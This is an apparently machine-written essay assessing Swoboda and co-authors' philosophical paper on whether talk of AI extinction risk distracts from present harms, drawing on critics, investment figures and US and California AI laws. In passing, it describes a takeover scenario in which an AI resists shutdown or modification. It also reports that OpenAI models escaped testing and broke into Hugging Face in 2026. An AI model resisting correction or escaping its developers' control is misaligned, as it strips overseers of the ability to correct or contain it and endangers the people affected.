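# Torben Swoboda and co-authors on whether talk of AI extinction risk distracts from present harms

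## The paper and the critics it answers

The Distraction Argument is the claim that talk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) takes attention away from harms that AI systems already cause. It became a common reply to extinction warnings in 2023. That year Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and more than a hundred AI professors joined company executives in signing a statement on extinction risk. Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that such risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms. People still complain about distraction. The quoted phrase in the title of Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

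The name "Distraction Argument" comes from *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper by Swoboda, Uuk and five colleagues. They rewrite the objection as premises and a conclusion, compare the premises with the available evidence, and find the conclusion largely unsupported.

### Authors, aim and method

Torben Swoboda, the lead author, works at the Institute of Philosophy of KU Leuven in Belgium and at Vlerick Business School in Brussels. Lode Lauwaert, Andrew Rebera and Ann-Katrien Oimann are also at the Institute of Philosophy, and Rebera and Oimann have posts at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels as well. Bartlomiej Chomanski is at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań and Carina Prunkl is at Utrecht University. The remaining author, Risto Uuk, lists the Future of Life Institute as his first affiliation and KU Leuven's sociology department as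 his second.

One of the authors belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. When Democracy Now! introduced the institute's president, Max Tegmark, it described the institute's aim as addressing the existential risk that AI poses to humanity. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and the preprint of the paper cites that letter approvingly as an example of people using a chance to intervene. The institute therefore has a stake in whether talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms. That is a reason to look closely at which evidence the authors chose where the evidence is thin, though it doesn't make their answer wrong, since anyone can check the premises.

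Swoboda and colleagues posted the preprint in January 2025. *Ethics and Information Technology* published the peer-reviewed article online on 25 November 2025 and in its March 2026 issue. The journal abstract matches the preprint's word for word, including an error that gives the first name of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as "Dennis". Peer review therefore did not change the stated aim or the choice of arguments.

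The paper was meant to correct an imbalance. Warnings of extinction had an academic literature, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The criticism appeared mostly in interviews, blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, where critics didn't have to set out their full argument. Swoboda and co-authors mention a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception, but otherwise find "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop the opposing position systematically.

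This is somewhat overstated. The preprint cites the philosopher David Thorstad only for a blog post, but he had by then written several academic papers on the subject. Thorstad (2024), in *Blog update*, listed five, four of them already published, and two of the five attack standard arguments for existential risk from AI. The distraction complaint had also reached an academic journal in 2024. The University of Washington's press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists criticise technology leaders for monopolising the discussion with talk of catastrophe. The preprint does not cite that paper. Still, the best-known critics did make their case in the press, usually in a few sentences, and their version is the one most people have met.

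Swoboda and co-authors use a standard philosophical method. They write each argument as a numbered list of premises with a conclusion, then ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises (validity) and whether the premises are also true (soundness). They assemble each list from several sources. They say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attribute no premise to any particular person, so the names in the paper are only examples of a line of thought.

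A numbered premise is much easier to check than the general drift of an opinion piece. But the argument under attack is a composite, so any of the critics can answer that their own argument was different, and refuting the composite may leave a stronger individual version untouched. The authors also selected the arguments informally, picking those they believed to be the most popular, and they report no count of articles or statements to support that belief.

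Besides the Distraction Argument, the preprint covers the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which dealing with ordinary human recklessness and malice makes special work on superintelligence largely unnecessary, and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, according to which people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system. Swoboda and co-authors conclude that all three fail to provide "compelling reasons to discount or deprioritize focus on existential risks". They don't estimate the probability of extinction or argue that it is high. Their reply to the Distraction Argument concerns the effects of talking about extinction, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could accept every step of it.

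### Existential risk and present harms

People on both sides of this debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues cite examples from critics and from a 2023 article by Yoshua Bengio, who takes the risk of extinction seriously. Philosophers often define existential risk broadly. Toby Ord, for instance, includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which humanity can't recover. In their preprint, Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge the broader meaning but use the term only for the risk of human extinction because, they say, the public discussion is mostly about that. Existential-risk discourse, in this sense, is public talk, research and advocacy about AI causing human extinction.

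Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and job displacement. They can be lethal. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against AI harms, gives the examples of police robots, self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians, and software that wrongly classifies people as criminal suspects in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023). In an interview (Strickland, *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*), she says the "x-risk" that concerns her is being "excoded", meaning harmed by AI systems, and she includes people who die slowly because such systems deny them health care, housing or economic opportunity. The preprint's definition counts all of these as present harms. This keeps the argument simple, but it also means that Buolamwini and the people she criticises partly disagree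 about what "existential" should cover.

Swoboda and co-authors describe two routes to extinction. The first is accident or misuse. AI could help a small group design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and it wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to do that. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The second route is takeover, in which an AI system has goals that conflict with human interests, resists being shut down or changed because that would stop it from reaching those goals, and is too capable for anyone to regain control. This route usually assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs well across as wide a range of tasks as a human does, or superintelligence, which exceeds human ability. Critics who call extinction far-fetched nearly always mean takeover,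 and an argument against takeover doesn't rule out the weapons route.

### Three claims under one word

The critics the preprint cites make three different claims, often in the same paragraph. The first is that attention is finite, so talk of extinction takes it away from present harms. The second is that AI companies benefit from this talk. The third is that the extinction scenario is too speculative to deserve the attention it gets.

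Buolamwini gives a careful version of the claim about finite attention. In the same extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, she writes that the problem with minimising existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important is that it "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her complaint is about people who play down present harms, not everyone who discusses extinction. She also says she isn't opposed to preventing fatal AI systems, and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

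Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made the point more bluntly in an interview with the newspaper El País, *The big leap in artificial intelligence will come* (2024). Mitchell lists disinformation, deepfakes and algorithmic bias among the dangers of AI, then says that putting "all the focus" on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Taken literally, this is close to a truism, since if extinction had all the focus, nothing else could have any. The open question is how much focus it actually takes. Mitchell's next answer is a little awkward for the argument, because when asked whether society is adequately addressing today's threats, Mitchell says yes, with a qualification about the difficulty regulation faces.

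Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on problems already known to exist, which she listed as amplified misinformation, biased training data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy. Ryan-Mosley (2023) reported her view from the time of RightsCon, a large digital rights conference in Costa Rica, in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, an MIT Technology Review newsletter. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues went further than most critics by trying to explain why attention to one risk would take attention away from another.

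The claim that companies gain is the main theme of a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues find two complaints in it. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation, leaving less room for other people with something to contribute. *Nature and the Machines*, a reply by Price and Connelly (2023), quotes the editorial's closing judgement: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

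Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and probably the most prominent of these critics, was harsher about motives. Swoboda and colleagues paraphrase her as saying at RightsCon that the same people who invest heavily in AI companies use the extinction story as a diversion tactic. She also doubts the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" with pseudoscientific research reports. The science writer Philip Ball has since made a similar accusation, and the summary of his view in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes extinction by AI as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself".

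In a March 2024 blog post, "Harms (Part 1: Distraction)", Thorstad blames a wider group. In the preprint's summary, companies use extinction talk to look safety-minded and so relieve the pressure on them to fix the harms they cause, while political leaders use it to cover their failure to deal with present problems. The talk can also make matters worse directly, by raising international tension over an AI arms race. But Thorstad presents distraction as one harm to weigh against benefits. Thorstad's description of the series begins by granting that efforts to reduce existential risk "have important benefits", and later parts cover surveillance, delayed technology and inequality. Thorstad planned a separate post on regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules in its own favour, so Thorstad, at least, doesn't treat distraction and corporate advantage as a single harm.

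Two of the critics were AI executives themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies promote fear. Aidan Gomez is the co-founder and chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was president of global affairs at Meta until 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*). Both dismissed the extinction scenario, though a company facing regulation can have reasons to do that too. Commercial interest doesn't settle who is right, since some executives signed the extinction statement while others called the subject a waste of time.

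Gomez and Clegg rely mostly on the claim that the scenario is too speculative. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*, reports an interview in which Gomez said he considers a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable. He called debating it all the time "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He wanted the debate to focus instead on bot accounts that flood social media with one narrative until it looks like consensus, and on chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. He would counter the bots by verifying that users are human. He repeated the complaint to the Guardian in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Swoboda and colleagues observe that he used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably there, and contrasted them all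 with "immediate" and "tangible" ones.

In the Politico article of September 2024 that the preprint draws on, Clegg held that current issues deserve full attention and that many forecasts of what AI will do are speculative and "somewhat futuristic". He had already complained of hype "running ahead of the technology" in Taylor (2023), *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*. Mitchell likewise called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". More recently, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, combines the charge of speculation with that of distraction, arguing that AI already does harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse.

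A critic can hold one of these claims without the others. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Whether companies profit from extinction talk is also a separate question from whether that talk harms work on bias.

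Whether the extinction scenario is speculative is a separate question, which affects whether shifting attention to it would be a mistake but not where attention actually goes. Some shift of money and effort may be justified if the risk of extinction is substantial, but even a small shift is a waste if the risk is close to zero. The word "distraction" blurs the two questions because it already implies that something deserves less attention than it gets. As a factual claim, it means that present harms get less attention, money or regulation than they would have got without existential-risk discourse. Swoboda and colleagues test that claim, and their formal version of it is largely about what companies and politicians do and includes nothing about how likely extinction is. Gomez could therefore be wrong about the factual claim and still think that the debate is an absurd use of everyone's time.

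## The first premise: four effects blamed on talk of extinction

Swoboda and colleagues reduce the Distraction Argument to two premises and a conclusion. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Existential-risk discourse has four effects:
   - (a) hype about AI and investment in it increase;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while urging self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
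   - (d) political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If existential-risk discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing present harms.

Conclusion: existential-risk discourse distracts from addressing present harms.

The argument is valid because it has the form of modus ponens: P; if P, then Q; therefore Q. Whether it is sound depends on whether its premises are true.

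Premise 1 joins the four effects with "and", so it is false if even one of them is missing. Few critics would want to defend such a demanding claim. They could instead claim that the discourse has at least one of the effects, but Premise 2 would then have to make the stronger claim that any one of them is enough to cause distraction. Swoboda and colleagues don't discuss this version, but they mostly address it by asking whether each effect would distract on its own. To defeat it, they would need to rebut all four.

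For each effect, Swoboda and co-authors ask whether the pattern exists, whether existential-risk discourse caused it and, if so, whether the pattern would distract from present harms. The first two questions test Premise 1, which is a claim about causes, so it isn't enough for a pattern to appear at the same time as the discourse. The third question is about Premise 2.

Swoboda and co-authors are sometimes too strict about causes. They look for another explanation of each pattern, and when they find a better one, they conclude that extinction talk isn't to blame. But it would be enough for the critics if extinction talk made already powerful executives somewhat more powerful.

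### Hype and investment

Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) certainly rose. Swoboda and colleagues cite Stanford's 2024 AI Index Report, which put it at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made investors interested in generative AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. If so, investment and worry would have grown together even if neither influenced the other.

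The dates fit this explanation, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter and six months before the extinction statement. But an annual total can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the warnings. ChatGPT could have started the boom, and dramatic warnings could have added to it.

The figure also leaves out the years before 2022, for which the critics have a better case. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could kill everyone, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is only one person's recollection, though he was there, and it concerns the founding of companies rather than the later surge in investment. Still, it suggests that warnings about a technology can attract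 people to it.

Swoboda and co-authors also reject the *Nature* editorial's picture of extinction talk as publicity for an all-powerful machine. Their counterexample is a 2024 article by Renan Chaves de Lima and colleagues on using language models and biological design tools to make biological weapons, which requires no such machine. The example shows that people can discuss extinction risk without flattering the industry, but not how often they do flatter it, and the warnings that reached the front pages in 2023 were mostly about something much more powerful than a design tool.

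On the third question, Swoboda and colleagues reply that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. That is possible, but investors in AI companies mostly want products. A better reply is that effect (a) has little to do with distraction. If companies used the extra money to release more systems that discriminate or displace workers, the damage would come from the additional systems, not from people paying less attention to AI's harms.

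### Executives and self-regulation

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in AI policy but deny that they are the only participants in the debate. Academics, politicians, philanthropists and civil society figures also signed the 2023 extinction statement, and many of them don't share the executives' possible self-interest. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by minimising risks. Money and existing power are enough to explain the prominence of AI executives without talk of extinction.

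The list of signatories is weak evidence here because it shows only who agreed with one sentence, while dominance depends on who meets ministers, who testifies and whose drafts end up in the law. The tobacco comparison is better evidence. It shows that an industry can dominate policy without talk of extinction, but it can't show that such talk gives AI executives no additional influence, because tobacco executives never warned that their product might kill everyone. The critics became suspicious because AI executives did give such warnings.

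Companies can also exploit a discourse they didn't start. Philosophers and independent researchers were writing about extinction by AI well before most of today's AI companies existed. An executive who borrows their warnings to gain a say in policy, and then uses it to argue for voluntary rules, would fit effect (b). The preprint concedes that pushing self-regulation "certainly has the potential to distract", but attributes the behaviour to ordinary commercial motives. The motive could be commercial and talk of extinction could still provide the opportunity.

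The clearest recent example of self-regulation is a voluntary accord from September 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Trump signed it with six industry leaders, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, in connection with a White House meeting about Americans' fears of AI. The companies are to maintain internal controls, hire an independent auditor and set up board committees to read the auditor's reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

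So the pattern exists, at least in Washington, and the paper's doubts about it look weaker than they did in January 2025. The cause is harder to establish. Amodei, one of the loudest advocates of slowing AI development, spoke at the time of "very real risks". Trump's reasons were different. On the same day, he promised never to stifle the technology's growth and described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. He would probably have favoured self-regulation even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

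The companies' record in California also fits badly with the idea that extinction talk protects them from regulation. In 2025 the state adopted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. OpenAI opposed the bill. If warnings of catastrophe kept regulators away, companies would hardly need to lobby against laws that grew out of those warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI later asked the state to toughen the law, after its own models escaped testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This request for binding rules counts against effect (b), although OpenAI had obvious reasons to look cooperative after the break-in.

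### Companies and the future

The preprint's discussion of effect (c) is its thinnest. Swoboda and colleagues find "limited evidence" that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks, and give two examples of companies doing something else.

One is Google's response in February 2024, when its Gemini model generated historically inaccurate and biased images. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline for more testing. The authors take this as a sign that companies worry about immediate harms, which can damage their brand. But Pichai was writing to employees about a public embarrassment, and a company can fix a faulty product quickly while still preferring to talk about the distant future with legislators.

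The other example is a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which the Washington Post reported in July 2024. They alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and his co-authors think this suggests that OpenAI tries to restrict discussion of all harms rather than using extinction as a diversion. But the complaint is only an allegation, and even if it is entirely true, the inference is doubtful. A company can silence employees about specific problems while speaking in general terms about future dangers. Gebru, who called extinction talk a diversion tactic, would probably expect a company to do both.

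Two incidents at two companies can't settle a claim about how an industry talks. That would require collecting a large sample of company statements (testimony, blog posts, submissions to consultations) and counting how many concern systems already in use. The critics haven't provided such a count either. Since they made the claim, it is fair to call it unsupported, but nobody has shown it to be false.

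The authors do grant that this kind of framing could cause some distraction. They attach conditions: it would have to be very abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly play down present harms. The last condition seems too strong. A hearing that spends three hours on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software, whether or not anybody disparages the subject. (Whether time and money really work like that is a matter for Premise 2.)

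More interestingly, they argue that the strategy would be foolish. A company that frightens people about future AI makes politicians and the public more worried about AI in general, and may get stricter regulation now. Later events give this some support. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. No company would distract people in order to get such a law. But companies do misjudge things, and a strategy that eventually backfires may still distract people before then.

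### Politicians and future AI

Laws are better documented than hype or framing, so effect (d) is the easiest of the four to check. The preprint's discussion of it is also the most out of date.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians can deal with present problems while judging proposals about future ones critically. They base this on three pieces of evidence. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. Later that month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He argued that it could burden the state's companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

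The veto of California's AI bill is weaker evidence against effect (d) than Swoboda and his co-authors think. Effect (d) concerns what politicians propose, and Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, an NPR story from August 2024, reports that the state's legislature had passed the bill. A majority of lawmakers in the most populous American state had therefore voted for something very close to what effect (d) describes. The bill was also linked to existential-risk discourse, since one of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Swoboda and his co-authors write that the evidence "contradicts" a causal link, but one man's veto can't undo the influence that got the bill through the legislature.

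Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the month the preprint appeared, which removed the paper's only federal example of attention to present harms. This weakens the paper's description of what political leaders are doing. But it gives the critics little support, because the revocation also ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report safety tests to the government. The new administration saw the order as an obstacle to innovation, and fear of extinction played no part in the decision.

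In September 2025, Newsom signed a catastrophic-risk law, SB 53, written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written SB 1047. Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, based on the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls it narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Even so, the preprint's main example of a politician resisting the focus on future AI had accepted a version of that focus, so the answer to the first question favours the critics, at least for California.

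The law didn't necessarily distract anyone. Two weeks later, in October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are programs that people use as friends or romantic partners. Both laws came out of the same legislative session, which is what we would expect if the paper is right.

The critics could cite the failure of the "No Robo Bosses" bill in that session, which would have addressed a clear present harm by restricting employers' use of automated systems in decisions about workers. Newsom vetoed it in 2025 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026), the same autumn he approved a law about catastrophic risks. But the obvious obstacle was business opposition. When a revised version, SB 947, was introduced in 2026, labour unions sponsored it and the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition, objecting to "overly broad definitions"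 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and employers in California may no longer rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

That law was one of many. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists measures that require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, require developers of clinical decision tools to reduce predictable bias, and strengthen protection against deepfake impersonation. Only one item is plainly about mass death, a law requiring gene-synthesis companies to check their customers and the genetic material they send out.

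Earlier in the month Newsom had signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can use companion chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law. Two other laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a system of independent AI audits, which could help address either present harms or extinction risk.

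All this considerably strengthens the paper's case on effect (d). A year after adopting a law on catastrophic risk, California passed more rules on present harms than most governments have ever considered. Concern about the two may even have been connected. On the day he signed the worker laws, Newsom attacked Trump for passing no comprehensive federal rules while industry leaders were warning about the technology's risks, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

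However, we can't tell from a long list of laws how many there would have been without existential-risk discourse, and a governor's press release is a selection of things he is proud of. California is also unusual in being home to the industry and having strong unions.

Present and future AI have become harder to tell apart since the critics wrote in 2023. At the time, the standard example of a speculative risk was AI systems escaping their developers' control. In July 2026 OpenAI's models did this in a limited way, and SB 53, supposedly a law about future AI, turned out not to cover the incident. A legislator who now wants to extend the law to such break-ins is responding to something that has already happened, so it would be odd to call that a distraction from present harms.

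The best recent evidence for the critics comes from Congress. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier House draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, that would suspend state laws for three years. If Congress cancelled state rules on hiring software and chatbots in exchange for federal powers over dangerous models, people would lose protection against present harms as part of a deal on future ones. The preprint examines whether politicians neglect present harms, but doesn't consider that they might trade away existing protections.

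How much they would trade away depends on the bill's wording. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the House draft covers state laws on the development of AI, so it would probably spare a rule about how employers use AI. It is also doubtful that worry about extinction is the main motive. One AI safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", so at least some of the people most worried about those dangers were not asking for this bargain.

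## The second premise: must the two concerns compete?

A critic who proved all four effects would still need Premise 2, which says that present harms lose out as a result. Swoboda and colleagues respond to this premise in a single paragraph, mainly by arguing that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum". A resource is zero-sum when giving more of it to one concern leaves equally less for others, as with the minutes of a one-hour hearing.

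Swoboda and co-authors think that talk of extinction may widen interest in other risks. Extinction is so large an outcome that anyone thinking about it has to consider many ways it could happen, and they cite some "suggestive empirical evidence" that attention to other risks can grow too. Earlier in the preprint, they say that regulating present harms may also lower the risk of extinction. Mandatory testing before release, for example, could catch both biased and dangerous models. They also point out that many people who worry about extinction care about present harms as well, so these people's warnings strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

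The point about regulation shows that people who fear extinction have a reason to support rules against present harms, if those rules also make extinction less likely. It doesn't show that talking about extinction gets the rules passed. The reply that attention is "not always zero-sum" is also weak, because the critics only need attention to be scarce enough that talk of extinction has drawn some of it away from present harms.

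Swoboda and his co-authors more or less accept this. They concede that the four effects could "in principle and in practice" lead to some distraction, though not necessarily to a significant amount. Their example is data governance. Someone worried about present harms may want developers to clean bias and toxic language out of the data they train a model on, while some models of extinction risk would count that work as ineffective. The authors don't explain why, but presumably removing slurs from the training text wouldn't stop a system from pursuing dangerous goals or from helping someone design a virus. A team with ten engineers would have to choose. (The choice may be less stark than it looks, since a team that can filter out toxic text can probably use the same tools to filter out instructions for making pathogens.)

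This concession is bigger than it seems. The conclusion of the reconstructed argument doesn't depend on how much distraction there is, so any distraction would make it true, and only the amount remains in dispute.

### Compared with what?

Existential-risk discourse distracts from present harms if they get less attention than they would have without it. Measuring distraction therefore requires an estimate of how much attention they would have got. Suppose, for example, that present harms get all 100 units of the attention people pay to the dangers of AI. A few years later people pay 150 units, with 110 going to present harms and 40 to extinction. If nobody had talked about extinction, present harms would have got 130, because people were using AI more and running into more of its faults. The discourse has then distracted from present harms, even though they get more attention than before.

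| | Earlier | Later, with talk of extinction | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Extinction | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| Share for present harms | 100% | 73% | 100% |

Distraction here is 130 minus 110, or 20 units. A critic could point out that the share going to present harms has fallen to 73%, and a defender could reply that the amount has risen by 10 units, but neither number measures distraction.

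Attention isn't zero-sum between the two concerns in this example. Extinction gained 40 units and present harms lost only 20, so the other 20 came from somewhere else, perhaps sport or celebrity news. If their combined total had been fixed at 130, present harms would have dropped to 90. But present harms still lost attention, so showing that attention isn't zero-sum doesn't show that there was no distraction.

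The observed figures are also consistent with the opposite story. If present harms would have reached only 95 units without the talk of extinction, that talk added 15. The answer depends on the last column of the table, which nobody can observe.

Swoboda and colleagues support their verdict with evidence that attention to immediate concerns "has not decreased, and in some cases has even grown". The same is true in the invented example, even though present harms lost 20 units there. Rising attention rules out the crudest version of the complaint, in which extinction crowds out everything else, but it doesn't refute distraction. Critics can't show distraction by counting headlines about extinction either. Both sides need a statistical model or an experiment to estimate how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

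### The case for competition

Richards and colleagues, writing in Noema, argue that people can't simply agree to make every AI risk a priority because people and institutions have finite attention and resources. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention tends to concentrate on a few subjects. If that is right, a dramatic subject could take more attention than anyone would have chosen to give it.

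This is a plausible mechanism, but the fact that attention is finite doesn't determine which subjects lose it. The 40 units that go to extinction could come from subjects that have nothing to do with AI. The other priorities that Richards and colleagues worry about include climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. The tendency to follow others could also help present harms, because an editor who hires a reporter to cover AI doom will want other stories about AI too.

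Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the full zero-sum claim that spending resources on one imagined future "inevitably implies a redirecting of resources" from another future or from a present issue. "Inevitably" is too strong if it means that the resources must come from work on present harms, for the reason just given. They worry more specifically about regulation. They think frightening scenarios draw the attention of politicians, who then prepare for systems that don't exist while big technology companies gain power and police use AI against vulnerable groups. They give California's vetoed bill SB 1047 as an example, quoting a description of the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

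The main evidence from Bareis and his co-authors is a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, almost none of which discuss the infrastructure, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. But they chose papers whose main subject was existential risk, so the review shows only that this literature neglects those topics. It doesn't show that academics would have written more about corporate power if they had never heard of superintelligence. Some of the political examples are also doubtful. Bareis and his co-authors say the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, but Andreessen has publicly argued that AI will not destroy the world.

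*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is about the revival of extinction warnings that year, also discusses power. It credits Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, with the argument that stories of an imminent takeover distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. Pointing to new laws on deepfakes and chatbots does little to answer this version of the complaint, because a legislature could pass dozens of them and leave the largest companies as powerful as before.

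The best argument that the two concerns compete is about how people rank them, not about scarce attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp grant that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this breaks down once people treat extinction as categorically more important than present harms. They criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, which gives a result larger than any benefit to people alive today. Someone who reasons like this can never treat biased hiring software as a comparable problem, however large the budget.

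That is a fair objection to anyone who takes such calculations literally, but it applies to fewer people than Müller and Spielkamp suggest, because ranking extinction first doesn't require longtermism. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that estimate has a reason to put extinction above most present harms, even without counting future generations. Nor does a high ranking mean that extinction should get all the money. Once the most promising projects have enough, further funding may do more good elsewhere.

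### Against a forced choice

Carina Prunkl, one of the seven authors, had written about this division five years before the preprint. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that researchers who divide AI issues into "near-term" and "long-term" are mixing up four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
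- **Impacts:** are the effects immediate or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do researchers understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the work cover effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Each of these is a spectrum, and an issue can be at the near end of one and the far end of another. For example, algorithms already in use could make inequality worse for generations, which would be a long-term impact of present capabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that such issues get neglected because they belong to neither camp.

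Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the two labels make people misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

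The preprint doesn't cite this earlier paper. It sets existential risk against the harms of "AI today", which largely restores the two-way division that Prunkl had criticised, although the critics were already using that division. The four questions don't remove all competition, since a funder with one grant to give still has to choose. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that work on extreme risks and work on well-understood problems are "somewhat in tension", and suspect that this tension is a main cause of the split.

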